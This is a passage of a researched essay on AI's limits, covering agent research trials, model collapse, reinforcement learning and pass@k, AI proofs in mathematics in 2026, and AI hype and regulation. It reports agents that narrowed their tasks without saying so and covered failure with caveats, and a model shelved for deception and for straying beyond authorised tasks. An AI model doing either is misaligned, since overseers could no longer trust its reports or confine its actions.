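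In one test, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received the research questions, without the findings, from two teams' papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agent had six days, $3,000 of computing credit for the model, more for experiments, and access to the web. Researchers from both teams then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

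They rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the other scored 1. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents' engineering was much better than their judgement. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that kept crashing, with almost no technical help. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's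 nine-page limit.

The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. This weakness may not be permanent. If AI can judge research reliably, developers can use its judgements as the score for reinforcement learning, which makes open-ended research more like a verifiable task. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their experiment can't show whether AI reviewers are reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate.

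Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model probably didn't cause them. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had a similar result in natural science. It asked agents to write follow-ups to 15 papers from American national laboratories, in directions the papers' own authors had proposed. The agents checked their results too leniently, seldom abandoned a failing approach and narrowed the task without saying so. They had been told what to investigate, so a lack of ideas can't have been the only problem.

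METR sees AI models improving on hard-to-score tasks, but from a low base. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Staff judgements are less precise than timings, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

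Companies' records of their own work show AI agents performing less well than benchmarks suggest. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours, and 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. Programmers can test such code, so this failure rate doesn't fit a simple division between verifiable and open-ended work. A task's size, missing context or unusual requirements can evidently make an agent fail even when someone could check the answer.

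Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's data to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do in practice. He estimated from benchmark scores that the best models should succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of nearly 27 hours. That is 133 times the figure inside OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because some of the tasks that employees gave the agents may have been impossible, and the ratio fell to 33 when he compared the same models, though that is still very large. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees.

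### Which limits are likely to last?

Confident claims about what language models can never do have not held up well. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but models answered such questions correctly within a year or so. His later argument about compounding errors implied that 27-hour tasks would be hopeless for them. The rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores is another reason to attach a date to any statement about what AI can't do.

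Poor research judgement, failure to follow long instructions and a tendency not to admit ignorance seem to be limits of current AI systems. Nobody has shown that they result from the design of neural networks, and developers know of ways to reduce at least the last one. Progress could still stay slow for years without a reliable way to score good judgement. There is a separate dispute about whether a model can go beyond the human knowledge it learned from. But no argument so far has established a permanent limit that applies to machines and not to people.

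The limits on AI systems that are most likely to be permanent come from the world outside them. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather after rounding one number from 0.506127 to 0.506, and the simulated weather soon became completely different from the original run. Systems in which tiny differences grow like this are called chaotic. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements ten times as accurate would extend a useful forecast by only about a week. In reality, errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks.

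AI can do much better than older methods without removing such a limit. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, beat the leading conventional system on 90 per cent of the measures its developers tested, for forecasts up to ten days ahead. Chaos also does not stop a computer from producing realistic weather. This weakens Landgrebe and Smith's argument, because a simulated mind would not need to predict what a particular person will say on a given day to be intelligent.

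People's lives may be harder to forecast than the weather. In a competition that Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as children's school grades and families' evictions, using data on about 4,000 American families. Although the teams had thousands of facts about each family, the best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple formula with four variables. Modern AI might do better, but perhaps not by much, because the data didn't include events from the following year, such as an illness or the arrival of an inspiring teacher.

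No amount of intelligence can recover information that isn't there. Guerzhoy gives the example of a one-time pad, a code that shifts each letter of a message by a random amount and never reuses the list of shifts. Without the list, an intercepted five-letter message could equally well be HELLO or LATER, because for each word there is a list of shifts that would produce the intercepted text. A superintelligent machine would be no better than a child at guessing which word was sent. Missing information can often be gathered, though. A model that can't deduce whether a drug is safe over five years could help design the trial, but the answer would still take five years.

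## Can AI go beyond the human knowledge it is trained on?

Language models learn almost entirely from people, and some researchers think this limits what AI can add. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for this view. It compares a large model to a market. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and people can use it without understanding how anyone makes the product. Similarly, a model sums up a vast body of writing and lets people search, rearrange and restyle it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers.

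People can also observe the world, form new ideas about how it works and revise them when the evidence goes against them. Farrell and colleagues class language models with libraries and markets, which spread such discoveries but don't make them. On this view, making the models bigger wouldn't help, because they would only summarize human writing in more detail. *AI as Social Technology*, a later restatement of the argument, calls it a category error to treat large models as agents in the making.

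AI could still change society a great deal. Printing and markets also organised other people's knowledge, and they transformed whole societies. Farrell and colleagues don't rule out machines making discoveries. They grant that an artificial system could in principle do what human brains do, but in March 2025 they thought such systems were still very far from it.

Their argument, usually in a cruder form, supports three independent claims: that developers will run out of human writing, that models can only recombine the text they were trained on, and that much of what people know was never written down.

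### Will developers run out of human writing?

Developers have improved language models partly by training them on more text, but the supply of human-written text is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would use up the high-quality public text by 2024. That date was too early, for two reasons. Researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be more useful than collections of books and scientific papers, which made the supply of good text about five times as large. They also found that a model can keep learning from the same text when trained on it several times.

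Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised their estimate of the usable stock of text to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure was between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. A token is a word or a piece of one, so 300 trillion tokens are roughly 240 trillion English words. The largest training sets with a published size held about 15 trillion tokens at the time, and training sets had been growing about 2.4 times a year. At that rate they would reach nearly 500 trillion tokens after four years, more than the estimated stock. In a fuller calculation, the researchers estimated that the text would most likely run out in 2028, with an 80 per cent chance of this happening between 2026 and 2032.

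Progress would continue for a while after developers ran out of new text. They could train larger models on the same text, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate would bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before levelling off. Private messages and closed social networks contain far more writing, but using it would violate people's privacy and postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying ten million people to type for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, but it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

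Models have kept improving as this limit approaches, but more web pages may no longer be the main reason. In *A Stargate for Data*, the commentator willdepue credits much of the past year's visible progress to data that companies collected for specific purposes and to custom reinforcement learning tasks. This is one person's opinion, and companies publish little on the subject, but it fits the rapid progress in mathematics and programming.

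### What happens when models learn from AI-written text?

Models can also write training text for their successors. By 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day. That year, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that training on model-written text can degrade later models. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on the first one's output, and continued for nine generations. A prompt about medieval church towers eventually produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

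Researchers call this gradual loss of quality model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a loss of information about the real data in each generation. Rare things are usually lost first. If 2 per cent of the texts in a collection are in a rare dialect, and a model that copies the proportions perfectly writes 100 new texts, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of them is in the dialect. If that happens, a model trained only on those texts cannot learn the dialect, and neither can its successors.

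Shumailov's team saw much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original text in each generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when researchers added AI-written text to the human text instead of replacing it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proved for a simple statistical model that replacing all the real data always leads to collapse, however much text each generation writes, but that collapse is no longer inevitable when even 1 per cent of real data is kept.

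*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict these findings. It found that mixing real and synthetic data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. According to the overview *Context Collapse* (2026), a synthetic share of 0.1 per cent can halt progress.

Much of the disagreement arises because the papers make different comparisons. *Strong Model Collapse* kept the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaced a real one, and tested whether the model did worse than one trained only on real data. A model can fail that test without deteriorating further in each generation. And a developer who has already used all the human text has no more real examples to use instead of synthetic ones. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the human share falls towards zero, under assumptions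 that may not hold for real language models.

So model collapse is a good reason for developers to keep their human-written text, but it doesn't mean AI must get worse as AI-written pages fill the web. However, a model that avoids collapse doesn't necessarily learn anything new. Training on its own unchecked guesses about medieval towers, for example, won't teach it anything more about them.

### Can a model learn what nobody taught it?

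Checking a model's guesses can add information that was missing from the training text. If two of a model's eight attempts at a mathematics problem reach the right answer, reinforcement learning can train it on those two, even though nobody has shown it how to solve the problem. Someone still has to supply the problem and often its final answer, but a computer can check a formal proof that no person has ever seen.

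This method has worked extremely well in games. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero began with only the rules of chess and became stronger than any human by playing against itself. But AlphaZero could start with random moves because even a game between beginners usually has a winner, whereas a language model that fails at a problem eight times has no successful attempt to imitate.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore asked whether such training teaches language models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

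pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of its attempts (pass@1) has a more than 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts (pass@256).

Models did better on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but the original models overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than the version trained with reinforcement learning when each had 128 attempts.

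A hypothetical example shows how training could have this effect. A model that solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time would score 10 per cent with one attempt at each and almost 100 per cent with 128. If training raised its success rate to 90 per cent on one problem but lowered it to zero on the other, its score with one attempt would rise to 45 per cent, but it could not exceed 50 per cent however many attempts the model made. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that learning to solve some problems made models worse at others.

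Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. They found at least one sound solution to 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They concluded that the training helped models find solutions they could already produce. Training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one did let it solve problems it couldn't solve before, but that leaves open how the stronger model learned to solve them.

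*MATH-Beyond* (2025) supports Yue's conclusion. It collected problems that popular base models were unlikely to solve even in 1,024 attempts, and found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved few of them. But it also found that stronger systems, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, solved them reliably. The developers of those systems also used reinforcement learning, but on a larger scale and probably with better base models.

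Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that pass@k can fall even while a model is learning to solve new problems. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. Further training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but it makes the model's attempts more alike, so the model may stop solving some other problems. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 rounds of training raised pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent and lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6.

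Chen and colleagues then trained a model only on problems that it had failed in all eight attempts. It had no correct answers to learn from, but training still made its wrong answers less likely, and the share of difficult benchmark problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose above the original model's. Even under ordinary training, the model solved some problems that it had previously failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. Luck may account for some of the gains, because a model with a 1-in-500 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time.

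Other researchers have found gains by changing the training. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent that could search for information in several rounds learned to answer five questions of one type that it had failed 64 times each, and lost the ability to answer one other. On mathematics, which the training had left out, it gained three problems and lost three. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by giving models a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of their ability. But that guidance came from outside the model, so this is weak evidence that a model can extend its abilities on its own.

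Together, these experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve new problems, but that ordinary training on small models does so inefficiently. Pass@k is also a strange measure of novelty when a problem is very hard because, as Yue and colleagues point out, even choosing words at random would produce a correct solution in an astronomical number of attempts. If a model would need a trillion years to find a proof by chance, and training lets it find the proof in an afternoon, the training has in practice given it a new ability.

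### What AI discovered in mathematics in 2026

Open problems are a better test of novelty than benchmarks, because nobody has written the answers down. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced results from an unreleased model. Todd says almost no one had predicted these results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 722 papers about 372 open problems. OpenAI said the model had fully solved 63 per cent of these problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Four days after the release, 42 per cent of the results had complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and OpenAI had withdrawn three results.

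People contributed little to most of the individual proofs. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and that they took an average of about three hours of computing. But mathematicians had posed the problems and developed the theories that the model used. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check whether the other prompts contained hints.

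One of the papers made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs for which the function equals zero. Mathematicians knew that all the zeros still in question lay within a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at each edge of the strip. OpenAI's model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side.

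That result means the standard estimate of how many primes there are below a number x can be off by no more than roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would lower that limit to roughly x^(1/2). If x is 10¹⁶, the two limits are about 100 trillion and 100 million.

The paper introduced a new technique for sifting numbers, but presented its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Combining known methods can produce results that experts thought were out of reach. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said that no one had ever imagined proving such a result "without also getting RH", the full hypothesis. Human mathematicians also make many of their discoveries by combining known methods.

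The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is even harder to reconcile with the idea that models can only repeat what people think. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a puzzle that involves setting n switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Computer scientists had found faster methods, but according to the hypothesis, the time needed for the hardest puzzles must always grow by at least some fixed percentage with each extra switch. Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on this assumption.

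OpenAI's AI proved the Exponential Time Hypothesis false in October 2026, with a proof in Lean, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that a Claude model had found the central algorithm with no human input. A model that could only reproduce the assumptions in its training text would not have refuted the hypothesis. But people had invented the 3-SAT puzzle, improved the methods for solving it and stated the hypothesis precisely enough for someone to refute it. They also found simpler proofs within days of the refutation.

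An expert contributed much more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. He had guided Claude through months of repeated work, according to press coverage summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz also quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". One number theorist said that the argument drew on most of the past 50 years of number theory.

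Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper for people to read, and explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after members confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved exactly the right statement and that several independent programs accepted every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks and found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof builds on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that people spent years writing.

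These results show that language models can do more than repeat what people already know. The models relied on a huge amount of human mathematics, as a human mathematician would. A stricter test would be to train a model only on text written up to 1970, say, and see how much of later number theory it could discover. People also chose the questions, and Kirgis and colleagues found in an experiment with conference papers that AI agents were much worse at deciding which ideas are worth pursuing.

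### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example was that people can recognise a familiar face in a crowd without being able to explain how. A model can learn a skill that nobody can describe if it has enough recordings of the skill in use. Computers now recognise faces very well, for example, because engineers trained them on photographs, not explanations. Few such recordings exist of nurses sensing that a patient is about to get worse, or plumbers feeling that a thread is about to strip, although companies could collect more with cameras and sensors.

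The economist Friedrich Hayek was more concerned with knowledge of particular times and places, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that no central planner could gather all of it, because it is scattered among millions of people and constantly changes. Prices let people act on it anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they don't know why it is scarce.

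An AI trained on every book in the world would still lack the information that a particular ship is half-empty. The shipping company could connect the AI to its booking system, but might not want competitors to find out. Some facts don't exist until people make a choice. A restaurant owner can't look up how many customers will pay £30 for a new dish, because the customers don't know until they see the menu.

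Other knowledge comes only from experiments, some of which take far more time and resources than others. Checking a proof takes few resources because everything needed is on the page, but a description of a new drug can't show that it works, because that depends on what happens in patients' bodies. Suppose the drug reduces the risk of dying within a year from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, about 15 would die with the drug and 20 without it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 10,800 patients in each group and would have to follow them for a year.

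This difference affects training as well as research. A computer might check a million attempted proofs, and the model could learn from every one, but a million trials of that size would need more than 21 billion patients, over twice the world's population.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think AI systems can overcome their dependence on people by learning from their own experience. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) describes agents that act in the world for months or years and are scored on the effects of their actions. For example, a fitness assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million of its own.

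They concede that a system that had learned only from the reasoning of 300 years ago might think about physics in Newton's terms, and would need to make its own observations and run its own experiments to get further. Villalobos and colleagues likewise expect that AI will probably have to learn from the real world at some point to surpass human knowledge about it.

Silver and Sutton make a good case that AI could acquire such knowledge, but they give much less reason to expect it to happen quickly outside mathematics and software. AlphaProof could learn from 100 million proofs because each took little effort to check. An AI tutor with a million pupils could learn a great deal from one year's exam results, but it would have to wait years to find out how those pupils were doing at 30. It might also learn to raise marks by drilling pupils on likely questions, without improving their education.

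### Does AI weaken the sources it learned from?

If AI still needs human knowledge, it could reduce its own supply by discouraging people from producing and sharing that knowledge. Farrell and colleagues describe a long-standing conflict between people who produce information and people who distribute it. Writers and publishers, for example, need each other, but each wants a larger share of the money. Language models make this conflict worse because they can process nearly everyone's work at once and a few companies own them.

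The clearest evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024) found that activity there fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release. The paper measured this fall relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Experienced users also posted less, and the average quality of posts hardly changed, so the decline was not just a loss of easy or careless questions.

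Other websites have lost readers. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, who clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits when Google displayed an AI summary and 15 per cent when it didn't. Some of this gap may be because Google shows summaries for questions that are easy to answer. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year, and blamed AI summaries and social media. Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer volunteer editors and donors, but a fall in page views alone doesn't show that the articles have become worse.

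AI could also make what people write more uniform. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), writers who received story ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers generally rated higher, but their stories were more alike than those of writers who worked without help. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in the situations most common in their training data, which would add to this effect. As a remedy, they suggest building groups of models with different perspectives that debate each other.

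Many programmers who no longer post on Stack Overflow now describe their problems to a chatbot and tell it whether its solution worked. The company that runs the chatbot may be able to train its next model on those conversations, but other programmers with the same problem can't find those conversations with a search engine.

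## Do the interests of AI companies restrain its effects or inflate the claims?

Because the companies that own the leading AI models stand to gain or lose enormous sums, critics conclude that nobody should trust their claims about AI. Critics also conclude that these companies will keep AI's effects within ordinary bounds, since they would not profit from giving abundance away or killing their customers. But a company's honesty about AI does not determine whether its products are safe, since it could exaggerate the effects of harmless products or describe a danger honestly and still build the dangerous product.

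### How a promise becomes hard to drop

Sociologists of expectations study the effects a promise has before anyone knows whether it will come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as looking at the future instead of into it. An inventor without a product has little to offer investors except a promise. If people find the promise attractive, they contribute money and work, which makes the product more likely to exist.

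Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. Suppose a start-up announces that its AI will read X-rays better than doctors within five years. Investors put in $50 million and set yearly targets. A rival starts its own project for fear of being left behind, and hospitals begin to plan for fewer radiologists. By the third year the founder may have doubts, but admitting them would put the next round of funding and employees' jobs at risk. One of Van Lente's cases was the worldwide race for high-definition television, in which European governments and firms spent heavily on an analogue system that digital television soon made obsolete.

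Exaggerating is also risky. Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people, and noted that innovators have to inflate a field's promise but can lose their reputations and their investors' money if they go too far. A company that will need more funding in two years therefore has some reason to promise only what it can deliver, though a founder who plans to sell shares before then has less reason to do so.

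Calling a project "AI" can itself be an inflated claim. Rehak cites a 2022 German report on public administration, which found that officials often described projects as AI when the projects used conventional software.

### Deep hype

Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints people. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that some hype lasts because its promises are too vast and distant to check. He calls this deep hype. His main example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can.

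Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise of AGI. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for regulation, the economy, rivalry between countries, human survival and ethics. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed that OpenAI will have achieved AGI once it can generate at least $100 billion in profits, a target that a company could meet with a very popular chatbot.

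On this account, predictions of doom help AI companies as much as predictions of abundance do, because both make AGI seem close and enormously important. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the predictions of doom "wishful worries", David Brock's phrase for imagined threats that distract people from present ones. He also points out that Sam Altman warned the US Senate about AI's dangers in May 2023 while backing Worldcoin, a company that sells a way to prove one's identity in a world full of AI.

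The theory of deep hype explains well why investors tolerate such vagueness, but it is a poor test of whether a claim is false. It counts optimism, pessimism, and both short-term and long-term forecasts as deep hype, so it is hard to think of anything an AI company could say that would count against it. Some of the claims are also easier to check than the theory allows. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, and that date is now close. Belsunces Gonçalves treats AGI as technically infeasible, but that is disputed.

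### Criti-hype

Critics can spread a company's exaggerations without meaning to. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, calls this criti-hype. The critic accepts what the advertising says a product can do, then presents those abilities as a threat. Motherboard, the technology section of *Vice*, applied the idea to predictions that AI will launch nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips, and admitted that it likes such stories itself.

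Before the AI boom, the British consultancy Cambridge Analytica told clients that it could influence voters with psychological profiles, and many critics later repeated this claim as a warning about the end of democracy. Britain's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that the firm had mostly used widely available methods, and that its own staff had doubted some of them. The firm had still misused the data of millions of Facebook users, which was harmful whether or not the profiles influenced voters.

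*Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, recounts Vinsel's later complaint that researchers who say they care about the harms of technology often study fashionable inventions that hardly anyone uses yet. Some fierce critics of AI think the talk of hype has gone too far. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer worry that people who dismiss AI as a bubble, or warnings about it as advertising, will fail to understand what it is already doing to jobs and free speech.

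Whether a warning is criti-hype depends on where the critic got the evidence. A critic who calls AI dangerously persuasive because a vendor boasted about it is repeating the vendor's marketing. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional canvassers and counted the donations, so their finding doesn't depend on a vendor's claims.

### Do companies warn about AI to get favourable laws?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused the heads of large AI companies of wanting the government to protect them from start-ups. He compared them to bootleggers who supported American bans on alcohol because the bans removed their legal competitors. He compared some other people who warn about AI to the Baptists who supported the bans on principle.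 David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, called Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposals for AI legislation "regulatory capture", according to Axios (December 2026) in *AI leaders beg*.

The cost of safety audits could favour large companies over small ones. An audit that costs $20 million a year would take 0.04 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but two-thirds of the revenue of one that earns $30 million. A slowdown also benefits whichever company is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Karpf favours regulation but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

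Amodei's proposals only partly fit the charge of regulatory capture. A company that wanted to capture its regulators would normally ask for one weak national law that overrides stricter state laws and protects it from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as asking for nearly the opposite. He wants states to be mostly free to go further, and he does not want obeying the law to protect a company that causes harm through carelessness. But he also wants governments to make rivals admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic has already done.

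His rivals' reactions don't settle the matter either. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed his September call within a day. Firms trailing Anthropic had no obvious reason to help it stay ahead, although a group of large firms might all gain from rules that kept newcomers out. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, disagreed with the call.

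The accusers also have interests. Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, has called any preventable death caused by slowing AI "a form of murder". If a financial stake were enough to discredit a warning about AI, it would also discredit his reassurance.

### Do the warnings cost anything?

A company's warning about AI is more convincing when the company also makes a sacrifice that an insincere one would avoid. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to work that included alignment, meaning efforts to make AI behave as its developers intend. These are real sacrifices in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

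However, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). One morning's rise is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons, but it makes it harder to argue that the announcement hurt Anthropic's owners.

Warnings from people who don't profit from AI are harder to dismiss as marketing. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In 2026 Joseph Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, cites Coxon as an example of vast exaggeration, and thinks that the technology industry sells both doom and abundance as inevitable. But someone who gives up a job at a leading AI company isn't obviously selling anything. Resigning is good evidence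 that people believe their own warnings, though they may still be wrong. The worry is also older than the industry. In 1951 Alan Turing told a British audience that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

### Interested claims can be true

In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest maker of the refrigerants known as CFCs, came out in favour of international limits on them. It had an obvious interest in the limits because it was well placed to sell the substitutes, but CFCs really were destroying the ozone layer.

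A company's claim is evidence only to the extent that the company would be more likely to make it if it were true. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. If the company would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time whether or not the model was dangerous, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent after a warning. If the company would warn 90 per cent of the time about a dangerous model but only 30 per cent of the time about a safe one, the estimate should rise to 25 per cent. A strong motive to warn can make a warning uninformative, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. When a warning is uninformative, the observer has to look at other evidence, such as test results or the record of company leaders' earlier forecasts.

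### Why companies might avoid both extremes

The argument that commercial interests will restrain AI itself has five steps:

1. An AI company has to earn more from its customers than it spends on building and running its models.
2. Customers pay for systems that do what they are told. Nobody wants an accounting program that moves money on its own initiative, however clever it is.
3. Accidents lead to lawsuits, new laws and insurers who refuse to provide cover, so the company tests its products and withdraws the dangerous ones.
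4. The company also has investors to repay, so it charges for whatever its systems produce.
5. AI companies will therefore build controllable, profitable tools, which will bring neither free abundance nor disaster.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports the second and third steps. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters reported that the model was more deceptive and worse at staying within authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Those faults would have endangered the public and annoyed customers, so OpenAI had both ethical and commercial reasons to hold the model back. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

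Insurance has been a weaker restraint. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard insurance contracts in the United States, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI. AI companies' revenue kept growing rapidly, which suggests that companies don't sell only what insurers are willing to cover.

### Who gains from a new technology?

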